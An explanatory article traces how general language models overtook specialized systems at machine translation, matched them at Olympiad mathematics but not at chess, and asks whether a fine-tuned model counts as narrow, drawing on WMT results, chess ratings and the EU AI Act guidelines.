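Specialized systems made most of the progress on translation before general models overtook them. From about 1990 until the early 2020s, the best translation programs learned from translated text and could only translate. By 2020 one of them had come close to professional translators on news stories in one language pair. General language models took the lead by 2024, and a year later the best of them matched or beat professional translations in 10 of the 16 language pairs that people judged.

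### The box in the pen

The classic argument that a translator has to understand the world comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator will normally need a different word for each. A human reader picks the playpen without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could choose the right meaning.

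In a 1949 memorandum that helped launch the field, the American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that the meaning of any word could be determined from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for an intelligent reader. His story about a toy box in a pen never mentions sizes, but readers know that the box is too big to fit inside a writing pen and small enough to fit inside a playpen. Word associations could even mislead a program. One that linked "pen" with "inkstand" would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, because it would choose the writing pen both times.

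Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People also know countless facts they have never stored. For example, anyone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five and fewer than nine. He accepted that a machine might draw such inferences, but nobody had proposed a way to make it draw them when a person would. He did not know how often sentences like his example occurred, and thought that some articles might contain none. But as long as such sentences sometimes occurred, a human editor would have to check the output, so he recommended machine aids for translators instead of full automation.

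Bar-Hillel's argument gave the reason for calling translation AI-complete, though the term only came into use in the 1980s. Shapiro later made nearly the same point when he called language AI-complete because understanding it takes encyclopedic knowledge. Bar-Hillel's contemporary Masterman (1959) took up the box sentence and argued that fully automatic translation was feasible if people would settle for "reasonably idiomatic" results.

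Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write that knowledge down for the machine, as the builders of expert systems later tried to do. His argument was an appendix to a survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which has a section criticizing "the Overestimation of Statistics", although translation programs eventually improved through statistics.

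### Learning from translated text

Around 1990, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM built a system that learned to translate from the records of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, it looked for the English sentence *e* that made this product as large as possible:

P(e) × P(f | e)

The second factor measures how well *e* matches the French. The system estimated it from more than 1.7 million pairs of sentences, by working out which words tended to appear together. The first factor measures how likely *e* is as a piece of English, and the system could learn this from English text alone. For "maison bleue", the second factor might be about the same for "house blue" and "blue house", but the first would be higher for "blue house", so the system would choose it.

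Later versions matched short phrases instead of single words, and Google Translate used this approach when it opened in 2006. These systems contained no facts about playpens and chose between translations by looking at a few neighbouring words. Bar-Hillel had called this method powerful but said that many researchers underestimated its limits. The method was general, since the IBM group had taken its mathematics from speech recognition, but a finished French–English system could only translate between those two languages.

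In 2016 Google replaced its phrase-based system with a neural network. One part of the network read the whole source sentence and turned it into lists of numbers, and another part used those lists to write the translation one word at a time. Google's researchers reported that it made 60 percent fewer errors on average than the old system, according to human raters judging simple, isolated sentences. The network learned from translated sentence pairs, usually for one pair of languages at a time. Google soon trained a single network on several languages, and it could translate from Portuguese to Spanish after training on each of them paired only with English. That network was broader than anything IBM had built, but it could still only translate.

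The *Transformer*, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models, was also invented for translation. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017. Earlier networks processed a sentence word by word, while a Transformer compares every word with every other word at once. It uses these comparisons to update the numbers that represent each word with a weighted average drawn from the others. It repeats this in several layers, so that each word's representation comes to reflect its context.

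Google's announcement of the Transformer gave an example much like a Winograd schema. In one version, an animal didn't cross the street because "it" was too tired, and in the other, because "it" was too wide. French uses "il" for the animal and "elle" for the street. The Transformer chose the right pronoun both times, while the version of Google Translate then in use did not. Google picked the example, so it proves little about the average sentence, but it shows that a network trained only on translations could make the kind of choice that Bar-Hillel thought impossible.

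The Transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU for English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier result, after three and a half days of training on 4.5 million sentence pairs. BLEU, the usual automatic score for translation at the time, measures from 0 to 100 how much wording a translation shares with a human one. The same design, trained from scratch, also did well at analysing English grammar. Like AlphaZero's training procedure, the design was a general method that produced narrow systems. Researchers later used it to build BERT, T5 and the GPT models.

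### The human-parity dispute

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that a system built on the Transformer had achieved "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers rated about 2,000 sentences from a public test set, one at a time, on a scale from 0 to 100. The system's scores were indistinguishable from those of professional translations that Microsoft had commissioned, and higher than those of the translations supplied with the test. Microsoft released its translations so that others could check the claim.

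Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's machine translation and the human one. Some saw single sentences and others whole articles, and they judged either accuracy or how well the translation read as English. Each row of the table covers about 200 judgements.

| Question | Text shown | Preferred human | Preferred machine | No preference |
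|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Single sentences | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Accuracy | Whole articles | 52% | 37% | 11% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 51% | 32% | 17% |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 50% | 22% | 29% |

Only the first row, the closest to Microsoft's own test, shows no significant preference for the human version. Someone reading single sentences cannot see that a name has changed from one sentence to the next, or that an ambiguous word has the wrong meaning for the story. Bar-Hillel's sentence would also be a poor test in this format, since without the earlier mention of the toy box a human reader would have less context for interpreting it.

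Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the test's Chinese sentences had originally been written in English and translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the original, so it is easier to translate back into English. On sentences originally written in Chinese, people ranked the human translation significantly higher than Microsoft's. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and they were better at telling the human translations from the machine's.

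Microsoft's result held under its own definition, but the test was too easy to support the headline. The critics did not show that specialized systems were far from human level, and in a fairer test two years later, one came close. In *Nature Communications* in 2020, Martin Popel and colleagues described a Transformer that translated English news into Czech. Judges who could see the context rated its translations significantly better than a professional agency's at preserving meaning, but found the agency's more fluent. The system had learned from translated sentences and from Czech and English text, and could only translate.

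### General models catch up

General models started far behind specialized systems. In 2019 OpenAI tested GPT-2 on French-to-English translation. Its developers had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training text, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. GPT-2 was not designed to translate, and its score of 11.5 BLEU would have been very poor for a system that was. A year later GPT-3, whose training text was 93 percent English, scored 40.6 from German to English when its prompt contained sample translations, about the same as the best specialized system's 40.2. It did much worse from English to German, scoring 29.7 against the best specialized system's 41.2.

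The best evidence on what happened next comes from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition that began as a workshop in 2006. Its organizers collect new texts that systems are unlikely to have seen in training, and people judge the translations. In most of the recent contests, judges marked each minor or major error and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The organizers also test well-known language models and commercial translation services on the same texts.

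By 2024 a general model was ahead in translation. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the top group of machine systems for 9 of 11 language pairs. Tower, a 70-billion-parameter language model that the translation company Unbabel had adapted for translation, was in the top group for 8, and OpenAI's GPT-4 for 5. Dedicated translation networks could still compete on some language pairs. TranssionMT, an older type of translation network, scored highest on English to Hindi with 91.3, though Tower and Claude were about one point behind and the difference may be chance.

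The following year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group of machines for 14 of 16 language pairs, and it matched or beat the human translation in 10 of them (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organizers chose difficult news, speech and social-media texts. They used whole documents, translated from the language they were written in, which removed two of the main objections to Microsoft's test.

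These comparisons with human translators are open to some doubt. The reference translators were professionals, but they revised their work less heavily than they would a legal or literary translation. Judges' scores for the same passages also correlated weakly on some language pairs, at only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese. Stories got the highest scores of any kind of text, perhaps because marking errors does not capture an author's voice.

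### Small specialists against large models

WMT has a separate category for openly released models with at most 20 billion parameters. The best of these in 2025 was Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Tencent made by fine-tuning its Hunyuan language model for translation. Another strong entry, Algharb, was a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The table shows human judges' scores for translation from English, with a dash where they did not judge a system on that language.

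| Into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Algharb | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Czech | 88.7 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 73.3 | 70.5 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 85.7 | 89.2 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 | – | 87.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 1.7 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 78.5 |

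Both small models beat every general model at translating into Chinese, their developers' home language. Shy-hunyuan-MT also beat DeepSeek-V3, a general model almost a hundred times its size, at translating into Czech and Russian. But its scores could collapse in languages its developers hadn't focused on. When the task called for everyday Egyptian Arabic, systems tended to write formal Modern Standard Arabic instead.

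Automatic scores had ranked the small model even higher, placing it first on every language pair but one. Its developers had used some of the same kinds of scores to train it, so it had learned partly how to get high scores. Tower had come first on every pair in the 2024 automatic ranking for a similar reason. In both years, human judges ranked the specialists lower.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge almost every entry, in 23 language directions. Two early rankings on that year's texts used language models as judges, so they are weaker evidence than human judgments. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) put large general systems such as GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. *Hy-MT3* (2026) compared Tencent's newest translation models with general ones. Tencent's best model scored 85.6 on the WMT texts, behind Claude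 Opus 5.5 at 89.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 89.5, both of which reasoned before answering. Among models that answered directly, Tencent's was about a point behind the leader.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got the highest score, 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. In a separate check, Tencent's judging method agreed with experts about which of two translations was better 60 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the average professional annotator. At this level, the differences between good translations are small enough that people often disagree about them too.

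Teams that once trained translation systems have also begun to use general models directly. The University of Amsterdam's 2025 entry to the WMT general translation task was a 12-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting language models to write and refine several translations of each passage, then having models vote between pairs of translations.

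### Languages with little data

Specialized systems kept their lead longest in languages for which little text exists. In 2022 Meta released NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), a family of networks that translate among 200 languages, many of which commercial services had ignored. When Nathaniel Robinson and colleagues compared ChatGPT with dedicated translation systems on 204 languages in 2023, ChatGPT did worse on 84 percent of them. It tended to do worse on languages with less text, and the amount of text was the best predictor of its performance.

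Two years later this had changed for some of them. On Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, Gemini scored 94.9, NLLB scored 75.6, and a model that one team had fine-tuned for Bhojpuri scored 68.7. Icelandic has far fewer speakers but much more written text per speaker, and Gemini scored 77.6 on it to NLLB's 24.1. Every system did badly on Maasai, which people speak in Kenya and Tanzania. Gemini came first with 9.8 out of 100, and systems often wrote Swahili, an unrelated language that many Maasai also speak. The human translation scored only 9.6 and the judges barely agreed with one another, so the Maasai ranking probably reflects the test more than the systems.

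Specialized translation systems can recover in less-resourced languages if someone collects the data. Tencent's previous translation model scored 67.8 between English and 64 such languages that it had not covered. After Tencent extended its training to them, the new version scored 92.7, compared with 79.4 for Microsoft's commercial translation service and 95.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. Tencent again ran these tests itself, but the size of the improvement suggests that specialized systems are weak in small languages mostly because of what their developers chose to train them on.

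### How much did breadth matter?

Charles University in Prague, where Popel's team built the Czech system, entered several English-to-Czech systems of different designs in 2024. Its document-level Transformer, built only for translation, scored 84.3, and a language model it had adapted to translation scored 88.4. The adapted model was also larger, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. Tower and Claude scored over 91. In 2025 the university again entered a network trained from scratch, with under a billion parameters, but its automatic scores were too low for it to reach human evaluation.

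In one respect, translation is better evidence than question answering or Winograd schemas that general models won, because specialized systems had more than thirty years of work and the resources of Google and Microsoft behind them. But those systems were not obviously stuck when general models arrived. They had improved sharply in 2016 and 2017, and that work produced the Transformer, which made general models possible. By 2025, all but one of the outside entries to WMT used a generative language model. Most teams fine-tuned one, and the results may no longer count as general models, but nearly all the teams started from broad pretraining.

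The answer depends on the language pair. By 2020, a system trained only to translate had come about as close to professional translators on English-to-Czech news as any system had. The case for general models is stronger in Bhojpuri. In 2025, Gemini scored higher than the human translation and Algharb, a language model fine-tuned for translation, roughly matched it, while NLLB, which Meta had built only to translate, was still far below human translators. For most of the other pairs that WMT tests, specialized systems made translation useful, and general models then closed most of the remaining gap with human translators, especially on long and informal texts.

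## Have general models since matched the specialists at chess and mathematics?

General models have matched the specialists at mathematics but not at chess. In 2024, two specialized systems needed up to three days of computing to reach a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general models reached a gold-medal score within the contest's time limit. At chess, the best general models of late 2026 play about as well as a strong club player without an engine's help. They would beat most people who play online, but any modern chess engine would easily beat them.

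### Chess without an engine

General models learn a lot about chess from books, websites and game records, but until recently many could not finish a game. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 language models play an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. Excluding models that lost every game, those that did not reason at length before answering won 0.7 percent of their games on average. About 72 percent of their games ended because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly choosing illegal moves. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, won 45 percent. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games.

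The stronger models then played Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. At its low-effort setting, o3 took 72 percent of the points against Dragon rated at 750 and 3 percent against Dragon rated at 1375. Kolasani and colleagues put o3 at 758 on the scale of the website Chess.com. The average player there is rated 611, and Magnus Carlsen, the top player, is rated 2839.

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, had 13 models play more than 800 games, mostly against one another. o3 came first again, but no model could beat Maia-1100, a small program that imitates human amateurs. Google and the data-science site Kaggle set up a third test, Game Arena, in which models play from text alone, without tools. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, o3 won its exhibition tournament in August 2025 with an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of xAI's Grok 4 at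 1395. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Google's own models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led the updated rankings by February 2026.

### One model, four ratings

These ratings aren't comparable. The table adds a fourth source, the online list *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* (Lichess is a free chess site).

| Test | What sets the scale | Random player | Maia-1100 | o3 |
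|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess | Engine levels matched to Chess.com ratings | −122 | – | 758 |
| ChessArena | Players' results within the test, starting from 1500 | 1524 | 2220 | 1948 |
| Game Arena | Estimated human rating | – | – | 1686 |
| Lichess Classical list | Programs with fixed ratings | 400 | 1628 | 1334 |

An Elo-style rating only predicts results within one pool of players. ChessArena starts every player at 1500 points, and a player that moves at random stayed near 1500 because several language models were no better. The language model o3 was well behind a program that plays like an average amateur, even though its rating of 1948 would indicate a strong club player among humans.

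The tests also differ in what a model has to do. In LLM Chess, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 73 percent against the random player when it had to request the board and saw it drawn in chess symbols. It scored 95 percent when the board came in a compact standard notation instead, and 97 percent when the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that it only had to choose a move. Neither change made the position easier, so these tests partly measure how well a model copes with their format.

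### How far behind the engines are they?

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, a 2026 Princeton paper by Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, tested unaided general models against eight chess engines and converted the results to Lichess ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, both below the median Lichess ratings of grandmasters (2730) and of FIDE masters (2470), who rank two titles lower. Each model played only 32 games, partly because a single game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

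The team had to weaken the engines heavily to make the games competitive. Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, rated 2085 when limited to 100 positions per move, about equal to GPT-5.6 Sol. With 3,000 positions per move, it rated 2838, above the median grandmaster. Stockfish normally examines millions of positions a second, so it can get through 3,000 in a few thousandths of a second.

Another open-source engine, Leela Chess Zero, learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its network rated 2987 in the Princeton test without looking ahead, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). That is 786 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the Elo formula predicts that Gemini would score about one point in 93 games against it. Leela's network has 240 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a leading general model, and can only play chess. Full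 engines, which do look ahead, are stronger still. Chessdom gives about 3000 as the minimum rating for entering the main engine championship.

Newer models have not closed the gap. In mid-November 2026, the Lichess Classical list ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon highest among language models at 2243, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. Gemini 4 Carbon had played only 13 games, and its rating had an error range of 2038 to 2449, so it may be no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February and was rated 2178. The list and the Princeton test give Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same rating, but the list puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, almost 500 points below Princeton's figure. Still, none of the ratings for an unaided general model is within 700 points of Leela's network.

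### From AlphaGeometry to AlphaProof

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students try to solve six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. Most of the credit is for proofs, so a correct answer alone earns little.

In mathematics, specialized systems succeeded before general models, starting with geometry. In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, which combined a program that draws every conclusion it can from the known facts with a language model that suggests additions to the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, the deduction program first works from the given facts but can't complete the proof. The language model then suggests marking the midpoint of the third side. This splits the triangle into two halves with matching sides, which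 lets the deduction program finish the proof.

DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry's language model from scratch on only 100 million artificial geometry examples, without human proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems, while the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9. The best earlier program had solved 10. A few months later, Shiven Sinha and colleagues showed that this baseline was too low. They combined an algebraic method from the 1970s with standard deduction rules and solved 21 of the 30 on a laptop, without any machine learning. Quite old narrow methods could therefore have solved much of Olympiad geometry.

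AlphaProof covered other parts of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Lean keeps a list of statements that remain to be proved, and each step, called a *tactic*, changes the list. For example, to prove that n(n + 1) is always even, one tactic might replace that statement with two, one for even n and one for odd n. The proof is complete only when both are proved.

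DeepMind's full account, published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes how AlphaProof learned to choose tactics. DeepMind pretrained its network on computer code and mathematical text, then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. These were too few for prolonged training, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, often in several ways, which produced some 80 million statements. Many translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is usually still one that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

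The training loop resembled AlphaZero's, except that the network suggested tactics instead of moves and estimated how many more steps the proof would need instead of who would win. Lean rejected any step that did not follow, and the network trained on the proofs that the search found. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated a large number of variations during the test, such as simpler cases and generalizations, and trained on them for days before it solved the original.

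At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five students solved. An improved AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. The systems did not work under contest conditions, since people translated the problems into formal language beforehand and some solutions took up to three days.

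### General models at the Olympiad

In July 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini, called Deep Think, and an unreleased OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary prose rather than in Lean, within the students' time limit. Only Google's score was official. The table shows who graded each model's proofs.

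| System | Year | Score out of 42 | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 (silver) | Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, using the contest's rules |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 (gold) | The Olympiad's own coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35 (gold) | Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public version | 2025 | 13 (no medal) | Judges for MathArena, a university testing project |

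The two gold-medal systems differed somewhat from ordinary assistants. Google had trained Deep Think further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on Olympiad problems. OpenAI said it had used no contest-specific methods. The faster version of Deep Think that Google released to subscribers a few weeks later reached only bronze level in Google's own tests. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model that had scored 13 points, solved five of the problems when Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had it repeatedly check and revise its own proofs, though they judged the results themselves.

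Specialists had improved too. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the 2025 problems. So general models beat the specialists of 2024 and matched those of 2025. They also needed less human help, because nobody had to translate the problems for them.

Developers have since moved on to harder tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement of September 2026, the model scored 98 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that the best score was about 5 percent when the tier opened in July 2025, though FrontierMath's organizer, Epoch AI, has since corrected many of the problems. However, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's creation and has access to many of its problems, and the test checks only final answers, not proofs. Specialists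 such as AlphaProof have no comparable score because a problem must be stated in Lean before they can work on it.

### Why did mathematics go differently?

General models have matched the specialists in mathematics but not in chess, partly because the mathematics specialists were easier to match. Chess engines passed the best humans around the turn of the century and kept improving, while AlphaProof in 2024 was at the level of a very good student with unlimited time. A general model rated about 2200 at chess beats most human players, just as one with an Olympiad gold medal beats most human students. If chess engines were no stronger than 2200, people would say that general models had caught up in chess too.

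Engines also gain more from speed than proof programs do, because the next line of a proof could introduce almost any expression. McCarthy's point about move trees that branch too much applies here. Kelly similarly contrasts engines that calculate with language models that narrow the choices by pattern recognition, much as people do. But calculation alone can't explain engines' lead over general models, because Leela's network also works by pattern recognition when it plays without search, and it is still far ahead of every general model.

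Training probably explains more of the difference between chess and mathematics. Developers train general models on mathematics because they can check many answers automatically and hope that the reasoning will carry over to programming and science. Chess skill attracts few paying customers, and Stockfish is free. When researchers do train for chess, the results improve quickly. Liu and colleagues raised a small general model, Qwen3-8B, from 1335 to 1776 on their scale, level with much larger reasoning models, although it still needed a list of legal moves to play well. In 2024 a DeepMind team trained a Transformer to imitate Stockfish's judgements of positions, and it reached a Lichess rating of 2895 without search. That network could only play chess, but it shows that the Transformer design, which language models also use, is not the obstacle.

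Results from an old OpenAI model suggest that chess ability depends heavily on the details of training. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643 on the Lichess Classical list, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol, a model almost three years newer. GPT-4, which is much better than GPT-3.5 in most respects, is rated 6, far below the random player. Nicholas Carlini found in 2023 that the Instruct model played well when he gave it the moves so far as an ordinary game record and let it continue the text. OpenAI researchers disclosed the same year that GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so GPT-4 had presumably seen good chess as well. The most likely explanation is that the Instruct model could use what it had learned because it was continuing a familiar kind of document, while chat models have to answer a question about a position.

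Mathematics also gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes than chess does. A model writing a proof, like a person, can drop a bad idea and submit only the version that works, and its developers can have it make many attempts and submit the best. A chess move is final, and the opponent is trying to exploit it. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it cut the player's expected score by at least 10 percentage points. In 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a mistake 11 percent of the time. A strong engine needs only one mistake to win, and at that rate Gemini would make about four in a 40-move game.

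Keeping track of the board used to be general models' most obvious weakness at chess. When Liu and colleagues showed the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the current position, 82.5 percent of its moves were legal, compared with 44.6 percent when it had to work out the position from the list of moves played. For o3 the figures were 98.0 and 86.9 percent. But correcting illegal moves does not make a model strong. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Tang (2026) connected a small general model to a program that rejected bad moves and explained what was wrong with them, allowing up to ten tries. On checkmate puzzles, the model's rate of legal moves rose from 51 percent with ten unassisted tries to 95 percent with the program, but it found the right move in only 21 percent of positions.

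The best models now rarely make illegal moves. On the Lichess Classical list, more than 99 percent of the moves by Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra are legal at the first attempt, but both are still rated hundreds of points below the median grandmaster. Errors in tracking the board may still weaken their play when they look ahead, because they have to keep an accurate picture of positions that exist only in their reasoning, while an engine stores each position exactly. Keeping track is easier in mathematics, because a model can reread each line of its argument.

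A general model might still be able to reach engine strength while remaining general. The DeepMind network suggests that enough chess training would bring one much closer, but developers have little reason to pay for that training when the model can use Stockfish.

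## Is a general model fine-tuned for one task a narrow system?

A general model fine-tuned for one task becomes a narrow system if it can no longer do much else, but many fine-tuned models keep their other abilities. When researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to work out what a pronoun refers to, the resulting system did only that. But a chat model fine-tuned on programming contest problems may still translate and write letters as well as before.

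People who argue about whether such systems are narrow or general mostly agree on how developers built them but disagree about which fact should decide the label. The deciding fact could be the *range* of tasks the finished system can do, the breadth of its *training* data, the *added work* its developers did for the one task, or its *adaptability*, meaning how quickly someone could turn it to a new task. Deep Blue is narrow by all four criteria, because it could only play chess, contained only chess knowledge, took years of work on chess and would have needed rebuilding for anything else. GPT-3 is general by all four. The criteria give conflicting answers for fine-tuned models and for AlphaZero, whose networks each played one game although DeepMind could train a new one in less than two days.

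### Range and adaptability

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) argues that progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be judged by what systems can do, not by the processes behind their capabilities. It rates each system on performance, compared with people who have the relevant skill, and on generality, which is either narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table gives some of the placements, which the paper describes as approximate.

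| Level | Performance | Narrow | General (as of September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, Winograd's early language program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
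| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Every game-playing program in the table is narrow, however its developers built it. But Morris and colleagues also list the best language models in the narrow column, at the competent level, for a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding. The same model is therefore "emerging" across all tasks and "competent" on a few. A fine-tuned model's abilities are even more uneven, so it fits poorly into two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five levels instead, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their complaint that Morris and colleagues treated it as binary. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general, which would suit a model that excels at medicine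 and is passable at most other things.

Morris and colleagues also count adaptability, the ability to learn new skills, as part of generality. They cite François Chollet, who in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. He argued that a high score on one task says little about intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. AlphaZero, for example, played millions of practice games. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) uses a similar test, describing a narrow system as one that people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure when its task or context changes a little.

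It is unclear whether to judge the adaptability of the finished system, such as one of AlphaZero's networks, or of the engineers who could quickly train another. Chollet's definition suits a system that learns for itself, as GPT-3 did when it learned a task from examples in its prompt. Fine-tuned RoBERTa does badly by this definition despite its broad training, because it needed so much further training on pronoun problems.

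### How the European Union draws the line

The European Union had to settle the question because its AI Act puts duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models". The Act's definition, quoted in a consultation paper hosted by Open Future (2025), covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a more practical rule. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on them, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion adjustable numbers on a large dataset takes roughly 10^23 operations.

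But this rule only creates a presumption, and the Commission decides by the range of tasks the finished model can do. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) describes two of the Commission's counterexamples, a model trained to transcribe speech and one trained to read text aloud. Both pass the threshold and produce language, but neither counts as general-purpose because neither can competently do a wide range of tasks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives other examples of large specialized models outside the definition, including ones for sharpening images, forecasting the weather and playing games. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* adds that a model below the threshold can still count if it is general enough.

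The Commission's guidelines have a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's general model. These companies take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and then they only have to document their own changes. The threshold determines who is responsible for a model, not whether the model is general. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

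### What specialization added in programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the general model o1, the company's first reasoning model, with a specialized version, o1-ioi, and a more powerful general successor, o3. OpenAI made o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a hand-made strategy for choosing which answers to submit. The table shows the three models' ratings in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website.

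| System | Rating | Share of competitors it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which did not reason at length | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also discarding programs that failed the sample tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, with the full hand-made strategy | 2214 | 98% |
| o3, with no hand-made strategy | 2724 | 99.8% |

The extra training added 134 points and the hand-made strategy 407, so most of the gain from specialization came from software around the model.

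Each IOI problem has several subtasks with separate points. OpenAI had o1-ioi write thousands of programs for each subtask, as well as random inputs to test them on. OpenAI then grouped programs that gave the same outputs, since independent attempts are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one. It ranked the groups using weights it had tuned on earlier contests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

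o1-ioi scored 213 of 600 points, about the middle of the human field, where 50 randomly chosen submissions would have averaged 156. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. That simple rule gave 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had also learned to check its own work. For a hard problem it would often write a second program that was slow but obviously correct, and compare the two programs' answers on small cases.

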